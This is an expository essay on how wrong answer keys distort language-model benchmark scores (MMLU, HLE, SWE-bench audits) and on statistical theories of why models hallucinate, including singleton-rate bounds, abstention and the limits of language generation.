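If a question is truly ambiguous, careful people should disagree about it, and asking more of them should not make the disagreement go away. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) tested this by collecting 100 judgements on each of several thousand questions, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators still disagreed on many questions. The best models of the time were almost perfect where people agreed and barely better than chance where they did not, and most of the errors the models shared were on questions where people disagreed.

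The effect of annotator disagreement on the Bayes error depends on how the benchmark's creators turn opinions into an answer key. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators say that a sentence follows and 40 say it does not. If the key records the opinion of one annotator chosen at random, even the best model disagrees with it 40% of the time. If the key records the majority view, a model can match it every time by predicting what most people would say.

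Experts also disagree about whether a question is faulty. Gema and colleagues had three annotators independently check some MMLU subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question contained an error was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Estimates of the share of faulty questions are therefore somewhat uncertain, and more so in some subjects than in others.

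### How wrong keys distort a score

A simple model shows what wrong keys do to a score. Suppose each question has K options and the key is wrong on a random fraction n of the questions. Suppose also that the wrong keys and the model's wrong answers both fall evenly on the K − 1 incorrect options. A model with true accuracy a can earn a mark by giving the right answer when the key is right, which has probability a(1 − n). It can also earn one by giving a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong key, which has probability (1 − a)n/(K − 1). Together these give

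$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-n) + \frac{(1-a)\,n}{K-1}$$

On a four-option test where 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 96% has a measured accuracy of 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05/3, or 91.3%. Its measured error is 8.7%, more than twice its true error.

| True error | Measured error (n = 5%, K = 4) |
|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5% |
| 4% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
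| 0% | 5.0% |

Halving the true error from 4% to 2% lowers the measured error only from 8.7% to 6.9%. Someone who knew only the scores would think the model made about a fifth fewer mistakes, when it made half as many.

If n is known, solving the formula for a gives the true accuracy, but for a strong model a small mistake in n can change the estimated error a lot. A model that scores 93% on a four-option test has a true error of 3.2% if 4% of the keys are wrong, 2.1% if 5% are wrong and 1.1% if 6% are wrong.

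The assumptions can also fail. A wrong key may reflect a popular misconception that the model repeats, or the model may have memorised the key during training. Either raises the second term of the formula, and a model that always reproduced the key's mistakes could score 100%. Wrong keys may also be more common on hard questions, which would make n much higher on the questions where strong models still lose marks.

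### What audits have found

Estimating n requires someone to recheck the questions. For MMLU, Gema and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each subject, and 14 experts reviewed all 5,700, using the original sources where they could find them. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether it matched the key. More than 9% of the sample was faulty. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

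Faults were much more common in some subjects than in others. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong key. Some college chemistry questions were faulty because they ran over several lines in the original source, and the copying process turned part of the question into option A and left out option D.

Gema and colleagues report that removing the faulty virology questions moved Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first. The change looks larger than it is because the first ranking covers many more models, and the ten models in the second all got between 37 and 40 of the 43 remaining sound questions right. A more worrying result is that some models matched the answer key in professional law and formal logic at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The researchers suspect that these models had seen the test during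 pretraining.

Vendrow and colleagues had several leading models answer each question, then inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and dropped badly written questions to produce what they call "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Of 300 problems in SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems, they dropped 27 and corrected the keys of three. Checking only these questions saves time but misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key, so the counts are minimums.

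Cleaning SVAMP reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of the errors measured on that test were real mistakes by the models.

Developers had begun to drop GSM8K from their reports, partly because they believed the remaining errors were mostly noise. The cleaned benchmarks revealed real mistakes that the noise had hidden. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a quotient that was already a whole number. Given 4,422 students and six seats per bus, it correctly calculated 737 buses and then answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

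The MMLU and platinum audits share 100 high-school mathematics questions, and they agree on 99 of them. On the remaining question, an expert in the MMLU audit had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Difficult benchmarks can have many more faults, partly because of how their creators choose questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, mostly in science and mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe a filter that rejected questions leading models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers selected the final set from these.

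A filter that drops the questions models answer correctly removes easy questions but tends to keep those with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer to a wrongly keyed question is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but match only 5% of the wrong keys. The filter keeps 20% of the sound questions and 95% of the wrongly keyed ones, so the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 20% before human review begins.

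FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its tools and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Researchers have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and theory predicts it would be a solid.

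The benchmark's creators then had experts check a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found disagreement on about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. The threshold for calling a question faulty therefore explains part of the difference between their estimate and FutureHouse's.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had correct keys and needed changes only to the written explanation, which does not affect scores.

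Their scores allow a rough estimate of how many faults mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose question or answer had changed. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the set. The scores of the other six models imply shares of 24% to 29%.

These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the models' own answers to help find faults and check repairs. A wrong correction that matched most models' answers would be hard to catch. Some corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of tokens the target accepts if the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because small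 numerical differences between hardware operations can cause rejections. The new answer is exactly 1, as the theory implies. The right answer depends on whether the question is about the algorithm or about running it on real hardware.

Wrong keys can also make a model look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence may be marked wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 points after the corrections. Wrong keys may also explain part of the overconfidence that the benchmark's creators reported for earlier models.

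#### Coding benchmarks

In coding benchmarks, automated tests take the place of the answer key. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real problems in open-source software, all screened by experts. A fix counts only if it passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

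Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The tasks that o3 solved reliably may also contain faults. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so by this measure models had almost reached the limit.

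However, models sometimes passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and correctly linked it to a later release of the software. The model had apparently learned about that release in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated screen of 731 tasks flagged 286 for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken.

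If models failed every broken task, none could score above about 70%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. Some tasks count as broken because their tests are so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Even without those tasks, about 25% would still be broken in other ways, so models must have passed some of these too, perhaps by guessing hidden requirements or knowing the original fix. Faulty questions can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the share of faulty questions does not equal the share of unavoidable errors.

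| Benchmark | Audit | What the reviewers checked | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | 5,700 questions, random within each subject | 6.5% of the full benchmark |
| SVAMP | Vendrow and colleagues | 300 questions, where a model disagreed with the key | At least 10% |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse, as reported by Ríos | 321 text-only questions | About 30% contradicted by research |
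| HLE | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | About 26% of text-only questions, inferred from scores |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59%, or at least 16% of all 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | About 30% of all 731 |

### Ceilings estimated from curves

Audits need many hours of expert work. A cheaper method is to fit a curve to the scores of increasingly large models and see where it levels off. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Their main formula relates accuracy Q, adjusted for random guessing on multiple-choice tests, to the amount of computing C used in training:

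$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

As C grows, Q approaches 1. Because some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with a ceiling below 1. The fitted ceilings were 0.903 for PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), 0.912 for HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), and 0.947 for LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word).

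A fitted ceiling includes everything that stops this particular series of models from improving, so PIQA's ceiling doesn't show that about 10% of its keys are wrong. The training mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and if it contained too little about some everyday skill, the curve could level off even with a perfect key. On LAMBADA, a sensible synonym for the last word counts as an error, which is a limit of the task rather than a wrong key.

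The ceiling also depends on the chosen curve, as the entropy floor does. The main formula predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average error of about 2 percentage points, and 3 points on HellaSwag. A more flexible curve did better on all three benchmarks with fitted ceilings. These errors matter when the ceiling is only 5 to 10 points below a perfect score.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, well above the fitted ceiling of 91.2%. Unless GPT-4 had seen many of the questions in training, the ceiling depends on the models and the fitting method at least as much as on the benchmark.

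### Wrong statements in the training text

Label noise in a benchmark changes a model's score but not the model itself, while noise in the training text can change what the model learns. The effect of training noise depends on whether the wrong statements agree with one another.

Suppose a fact has a true version and a false version, and a model prefers whichever appears more often in its training text. The table shows the chance that the model prefers the false version if the fact is mentioned 1, 5 or 25 times and each mention is independent.

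| Chance that a mention is false | 1 mention | 5 mentions | 25 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (occasional mistakes) | 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 60% (a popular misconception) | 60% | 68% | 85% |

When the text contains only occasional mistakes, more of it soon makes the model clearly prefer the true version. This preference forms even more easily if the mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers. When a misconception is popular, more text makes the model more likely to prefer the false version. Averaging does not help with facts that are mentioned only once.

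Training on many mentions of a fact can make the correct answer the most likely one, but the model still assigns some probability to false answers. If 20% of the mentions are false, a calibrated base model that samples its answers will be wrong 20% of the time, however much text it has seen. Always choosing the most likely answer avoids these errors, but if a misconception is more common in the text than the truth, the model will repeat it every time.

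Real models use the surrounding text as well as the number of mentions. A model can learn that encyclopedias and joke websites complete the same sentence differently, so its answer depends partly on which kind of text the prompt resembles. Post-training can change which kind it imitates.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) created *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its 817 questions include what happens if you smash a mirror, which invites the superstitious answer of seven years of bad luck. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had chosen some questions because the largest GPT-3 model got them wrong, which lowered its score. Still, the pattern is consistent with larger models learning popular falsehoods better.

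In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, but improved greatly after post-training with human feedback. The questions had been public for more than a year, so some of GPT-4's success may reflect earlier exposure to them, and human feedback also adds some information. But the network's size and pretraining text were the same before and after post-training. Much of the error that disappeared was therefore probably training-induced, meaning that the model had learned both the superstition and the truth, but next-token training had not trained it to favor the truth.

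## Why do facts that appear only once predict errors?

A model trained on text with no false statements would still not know the facts that the text never mentions. The singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, estimates how often those unmentioned facts will come up.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose 20 training documents each give one person's birthday.

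| Person | Documents giving the birthday |
|---|---|
| Ada | 6 |
| Ben | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 |
| Dev | 2 |
| Five other people | 1 each |

Five of the 20 documents contain a birthday that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 25%. Good–Turing estimation uses this rate to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next document will give a birthday that none of the 20 contained. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

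To see why it works, remove one document at random and treat it as the next to arrive. If it is about Ada, the other 19 documents still contain her birthday. Its fact is new only if it is one of the five singletons, which happens 25% of the time. For N independent documents, in which fact i has probability pᵢ, the averages are

$$\text{missing mass} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}, \qquad \text{singleton rate} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

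and they never differ by more than 1/N. A single sample can be much further off, and 20 documents are too few for a reliable estimate. With 100 million, a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use puts the estimate within 0.06 percentage points of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time. Web pages are not independent draws, however, because they copy each other. Developers also delete duplicate pages, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

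The singletons are evidence about people outside the sample. A model could memorise all nine birthdays in the sample and still not know the birthday in about a quarter of future documents, because those documents concern people it has never read about. The estimate therefore does not imply that the model will get the five singleton birthdays wrong. The 25% is a share of documents, not of people. Five of the nine people are singletons, but the other four receive most of the mentions.

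Real models tend to recall rare facts less well than common ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training. But there are many exceptions. The models in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

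### From missing facts to invented ones

Kalai and Vempala showed why a calibrated model will make up facts, although a model that lacks a fact does not have to invent one. In their simplified setting, each training document states at most one fact, every statement is true, and the model writes new documents without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning the training text does not indicate which unseen statements are true. Their example is a post saying a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Countless similar sentences are just as plausible, and almost all are false.

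Calibration here applies to whole statements instead of tokens. Among all statements to which the model gives the same probability, the average probability in real text must equal that value. In practice, this is stricter than calibration on tokens. A trigram model is calibrated token by token, but it mostly writes gibberish and so rarely produces a plausible falsehood.

Suppose the missing mass is 25%. Real text then contains statements from outside the training set 25% of the time, and a calibrated model has to give such statements at least about that much probability. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with probability at least 99%,

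$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about lunch contain a fact that appears once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

No general lower bound on the hallucination rate could be much higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises the training facts and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all unseen statements. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

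### Writing valid text and recognising it

People usually give a model a prompt, and the model can abstain. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to cover prompts and abstention by comparing two tasks, writing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Any model that can write valid texts can also be used to judge them, because we can call a text valid if the model gives it a high probability. If many of these judgments are wrong, the model must also make many errors when it writes.

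The version without prompts uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V and E | The valid texts and the erroneous texts, which together make up all plausible texts |
| \|V\| and \|E\| | The number of texts in each set |
| p | The probabilities of texts in the training source, which contains no errors |
| p̂ | The model's probabilities |
| err | The probability that a text written by the model is in E |
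| T | The texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/\|E\| |
| err_iiv | The error rate of a judge that calls a text valid if it is in T ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| δ | The absolute difference between p̂(T) and p(T), the shares of the model's text and of real text that fall in T |

Half of the judge's test cases are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from E. For any model,

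$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's only mistakes are accepting erroneous texts. Each of these texts appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The model therefore writes these texts at least twice as often as the judge wrongly accepts them in the test.

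Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Let B be the set of texts below the threshold. Real text falls in B with probability p(B), and only half of the test comes from real text, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to the judge's error rate. By the definition of δ, the model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this goes to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

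One unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and a model with no information about the birthday gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of its test. T is empty, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

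The theorem also helps explain why models make some kinds of error more than others. A judge can learn to recognise misspellings, so pretrained models spell well. Counting the letters in a word is harder because the model reads tokens instead of letters. Birthdays follow no pattern that a judge could learn. But the bound is weak for tasks with nearly as many valid answers as errors, because |V|/|E| is then large.

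#### Why pretraining makes δ small

The quantity δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes texts to which it gives a probability above a set threshold with how often those texts occur in reality. Anyone with samples of the model's text and of real text can estimate it. A model can achieve a small δ, like token-level calibration, without any knowledge of the language. For example, a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, because no text is above the threshold.

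As with token probabilities, pretraining reduces this miscalibration because doing so lowers the loss. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The loss becomes

$$L(s) = \text{constant} - p(T)\ln s + \ln\!\big(s\,\hat p(T) + 1 - \hat p(T)\big)$$

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If the model's own text falls in T 60% of the time but real text does so only 50% of the time, δ is 0.1, and lowering s to two thirds reduces the loss by 0.02 nats per text. An optimiser that can make this simple change will keep making it until δ is close to zero.

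### The singleton theorem

To apply the inequality to facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues suppose that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know", and both count as valid. Let sr be the singleton rate, leaving out abstentions when counting singletons, let N be the number of training examples, and let |E_c| be the number of wrong answers to prompt c. With probability at least 99%, every training algorithm produces a model with

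$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Training cannot depend on the answers to prompts that the training text never answers, so the proof in the paper's supplement treats those answers as if they were chosen after training. Any verdict the judge gives on a candidate answer is then wrong half the time on average. Doubling that half gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

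They also describe an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm that comes close to this bound. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest, apart from abstaining as often as the training source does. With probability at least 99%, its error rate is at most

$$\text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose 20% of 100 million birthday examples are facts that appear only once. To get the minimum error rate, we subtract two terms from this 20%. The term for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, because each question has 364 wrong answers. The sampling term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 1.5 points. A calibrated model must therefore give a false date at least 18.0% of the time, and the memorising algorithm does so at most 20.1% of the time.

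| Training examples | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With only 100,000 examples, the sampling term is larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no guarantee. These percentages apply when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors, and those who ask about celebrities would see fewer.

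### Does more data help?

More text reduces the missing mass at a rate that depends on how many facts are rare. In many collections, frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common item has a probability proportional to k^−s. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, have a heavy-tailed distribution of this kind.

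With N examples, a fact of rank k appears about N × k^−s times, up to a constant. This falls below one when k exceeds roughly N^(1/s), so most facts beyond that rank are missing. For s greater than 1, their total probability is

$$\sum_{k > N^{1/s}} k^{-s} \;\propto\; \left(N^{1/s}\right)^{-(s-1)} = N^{-(s-1)/s}$$

| Zipf exponent s | Missing mass left after ten times as much data | Data needed to halve the missing mass |
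|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 81% | 2,048 times as much |
| 1.23 | 65% | 41 times as much |
| 1.50 | 46% | 8 times as much |
| 2.00 | 32% | 4 times as much |

The value s = 1.23 comes from *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often 65,026 concepts occur in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works. The 95% confidence interval is 1.18 to 1.30, so ten times as much data would leave between 59% and 70% of the missing mass. At s = 1.23, reducing the missing mass from 20% to 1% would take about nine million times as much data.

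An exponent for scholarly concepts may not suit birthdays or town council minutes. Even within OpenAlex, the exponent varied from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics. The formula also assumes an endless supply of ever rarer facts, but the number of people is finite, so the missing mass for birthdays would eventually fall faster than the formula predicts. Finally, the formula assumes that additional text comes from the same source, not a richer one such as a civil register.

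This slow progress through rare facts may also explain why a model's loss falls gradually with more data. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats everything a model can learn as a list of separate patterns with Zipf frequencies. Training covers the common patterns first, and the reducible loss is the total probability of the patterns it has not reached. With unlimited model size and computing power, this loss falls as N^−(s−1)/s, just as the missing mass does. The exponent stays the same if a model must see each pattern several times instead of once, but a model that needs ten exposures needs about ten times as much data to cover the same patterns.

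Zou and colleagues confirmed these predictions on artificial data with 1,000 distinct tokens, which shows that the mathematics works but not that language consists of separate patterns. The Chinchilla study's data exponent of 0.28 would correspond to an s of 1.39, not far from the OpenAlex value. However, the explanation based on connections between distant words also predicts a power law, so we cannot tell from the shape of the loss curve which explanation is right. Both may be partly right, since next-token loss depends on how well a model predicts grammar and style as well as facts.

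### Testing the theory by changing the data

Nobody knows the true probabilities of facts on the web, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data they constructed. They took films from the IMDb database and wrote each fact as a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated each fact a number of times drawn from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which they adjusted to vary the singleton rate. They then trained each model on 10,000 facts sampled from this data and had it generate 10,000 of its own.

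The simplest models Miao and Kearns tested were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. But they found that such coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. A bigram model also invents films by joining parts of real ones, so some of its errors come from its crude design and not from missing facts.

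Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated some bigram models trained on 5,000 examples by counting a random subset of those examples twice. Double-counting 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effects at high singleton rates. Calibration got worse, as the theory requires. Counting every example twice had no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

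The benefit was less consistent in neural networks. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on invented biographies. With a singleton rate of about 28%, giving 5% of the examples ten times the weight late in training reduced the smaller T5 model's hallucinations by about 40%. However, its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving, whereas it kept rising slowly with ordinary training. In the GPT-2 models, the same change increased hallucinations, and adding the extra weight at the start of training reduced them by only 8% to 10%.

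Repeating an example adds no information and only changes how much the example counts in the training objective, so the hallucinations that disappeared were training-induced. The model still had not learned the missing facts. Miao and Kearns suggest that it produced fewer falsehoods because it more often generated facts to which it assigned high probability. As a result, it may also bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong.

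### Escaping the bound by abstaining

The theorems set a lower bound on the error rate of calibrated models, and a model can avoid that bound by giving up calibration in the right way. Take the example with a 20% singleton rate, and suppose the training text always gives a date. A model that answers every question it has seen and says "I don't know" to the rest makes no errors. It abstains on about 20% of questions, which makes δ about 20% and cancels the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make hallucination inevitable, and they expect post-training to reduce it while making models somewhat less calibrated.

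Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would teach a model how often writers abstain, but not to abstain whenever it hasn't seen the answer itself. If 10% of the texts that respond to birthday questions say "I don't know", a calibrated base model will abstain on about 10% of the questions it cannot answer and invent a date for the other 90%. Post-training can teach the model to abstain based on whether it has seen the answer, provided the rewards favour doing so.

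Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, any model that gives such statements some probability will, with high probability, hallucinate. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must be making statements outside its training data, since that data contains only truths. In this setting, a model can reliably avoid hallucination only by making no new claims.

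### Facts that are partly predictable

That conclusion assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but many are not. A model can work out that 17 < 124,398 without having seen that inequality, and Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their theory. They also note that a person who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, so a model could guess that person's next lunch correctly. A model that learns rules must still memorize arbitrary facts, however. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, show that a model with too little storage per fact will accept some falsehoods even if its training text contained every arbitrary fact.

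Scientific discoveries fall between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a group of promising candidates to the theory, each with a moderate chance of being true. If every candidate has a 50% chance, a model that proposes them makes one discovery for each falsehood. If the chance is 10%, it produces nine falsehoods per discovery. The missing mass that causes hallucinations therefore also contains everything a model could discover.

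To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two open models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, using training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. They counted an example as a singleton if no other material in the set combined the same elements. The models proposed more correct new formulas as the singleton rate rose, and the same happened in a second task on editing DNA sequences. When one of the models was tested on unseen formulas from the same database, its discoveries and hallucinations rose together.

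Partial predictability therefore weakens the bound but does not remove the pattern behind it. Some of the statements a model makes beyond its training data will be true, and the proportion depends on how much can be inferred about the unknown facts from the known ones, which is almost nothing for birthdays.

### Fabricated citations

References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Publishers, authors and libraries advertise published work, so most titles should appear many times in a large training text, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

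This is consistent with the theorems, which give only a minimum error rate. A low singleton rate means missing facts do not force a model to hallucinate, but other causes can still make it do so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store titles, and that a database built from the same training text would be more reliable. Their claim that references are rarely singletons is inferred from how publishing works, not based on a count.

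Evidence from Smith and colleagues suggests that errors have causes beyond missing data. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and automatically checked more than 8,900 replies. References were more accurate on topics with more published work, but larger models were also more accurate on the same topics. A larger model trained on the same text would have no advantage if the missing mass explained all the errors. Model size and the amount of published work together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy among 16 models.

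The instructions probably contributed too, because they required ten references with no commentary, even on topics with fewer than 50 published works. The models might have made fewer of these errors if they had been allowed to omit low-confidence references.

### Valid output or broad output

A model that repeats only its training data never invents a fact, but it also leaves out every truth missing from that data. Another branch of theory concerns whether a model can avoid both problems. In this theory, a "language" is any set of valid statements. The generator is given a list of possible languages and a growing set of examples from the true one, and it must produce new statements. It never receives an example labeled "invalid".

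*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that eventually produces only valid new statements, but covers less of the language as it becomes more accurate. The paper defines breadth as covering every unseen valid statement. It proves that, for many lists of languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both validity and breadth.

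Suppose, for example, that the valid statements are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown minimum upwards, and the smallest example so far is −5. A generator that never goes below the smallest example so far is always right, but if every integer is valid, it will always leave some out, however many examples arrive. A generator that outputs −6 gains breadth, but it is wrong if the minimum is −5. More valid examples can never rule out a minimum just below the smallest one seen.

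The same paper shows that a generator can achieve both goals if it is given examples of invalid statements. This result supports post-training on answers that people or programs have marked as wrong.

Later work allows a limited number of falsehoods. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the generator to cover valid statements promptly. Under this requirement, the generator can achieve breadth, but only by hallucinating occasionally. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) found collections of languages for which a higher rate of falsehoods does not increase breadth.

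The trade-off matters most for systems that have to propose new things, such as hypotheses or molecules. A chatbot that answers questions does not need to be able to produce every true statement, so it can give up breadth by abstaining and still be useful.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues for a much stronger limit, that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. The proof uses diagonalisation, a standard method for showing that a list is incomplete. It numbers all possible models, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question k as one that none of the first k models gives. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every question after it. The same holds for any other model from its own number onwards, so each model gives infinitely many wrong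 answers.

The argument is valid, but its "correct answers" have nothing to do with geography or birthdays. The proof chooses them because the models do not give them. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, although abstaining is not hallucinating.

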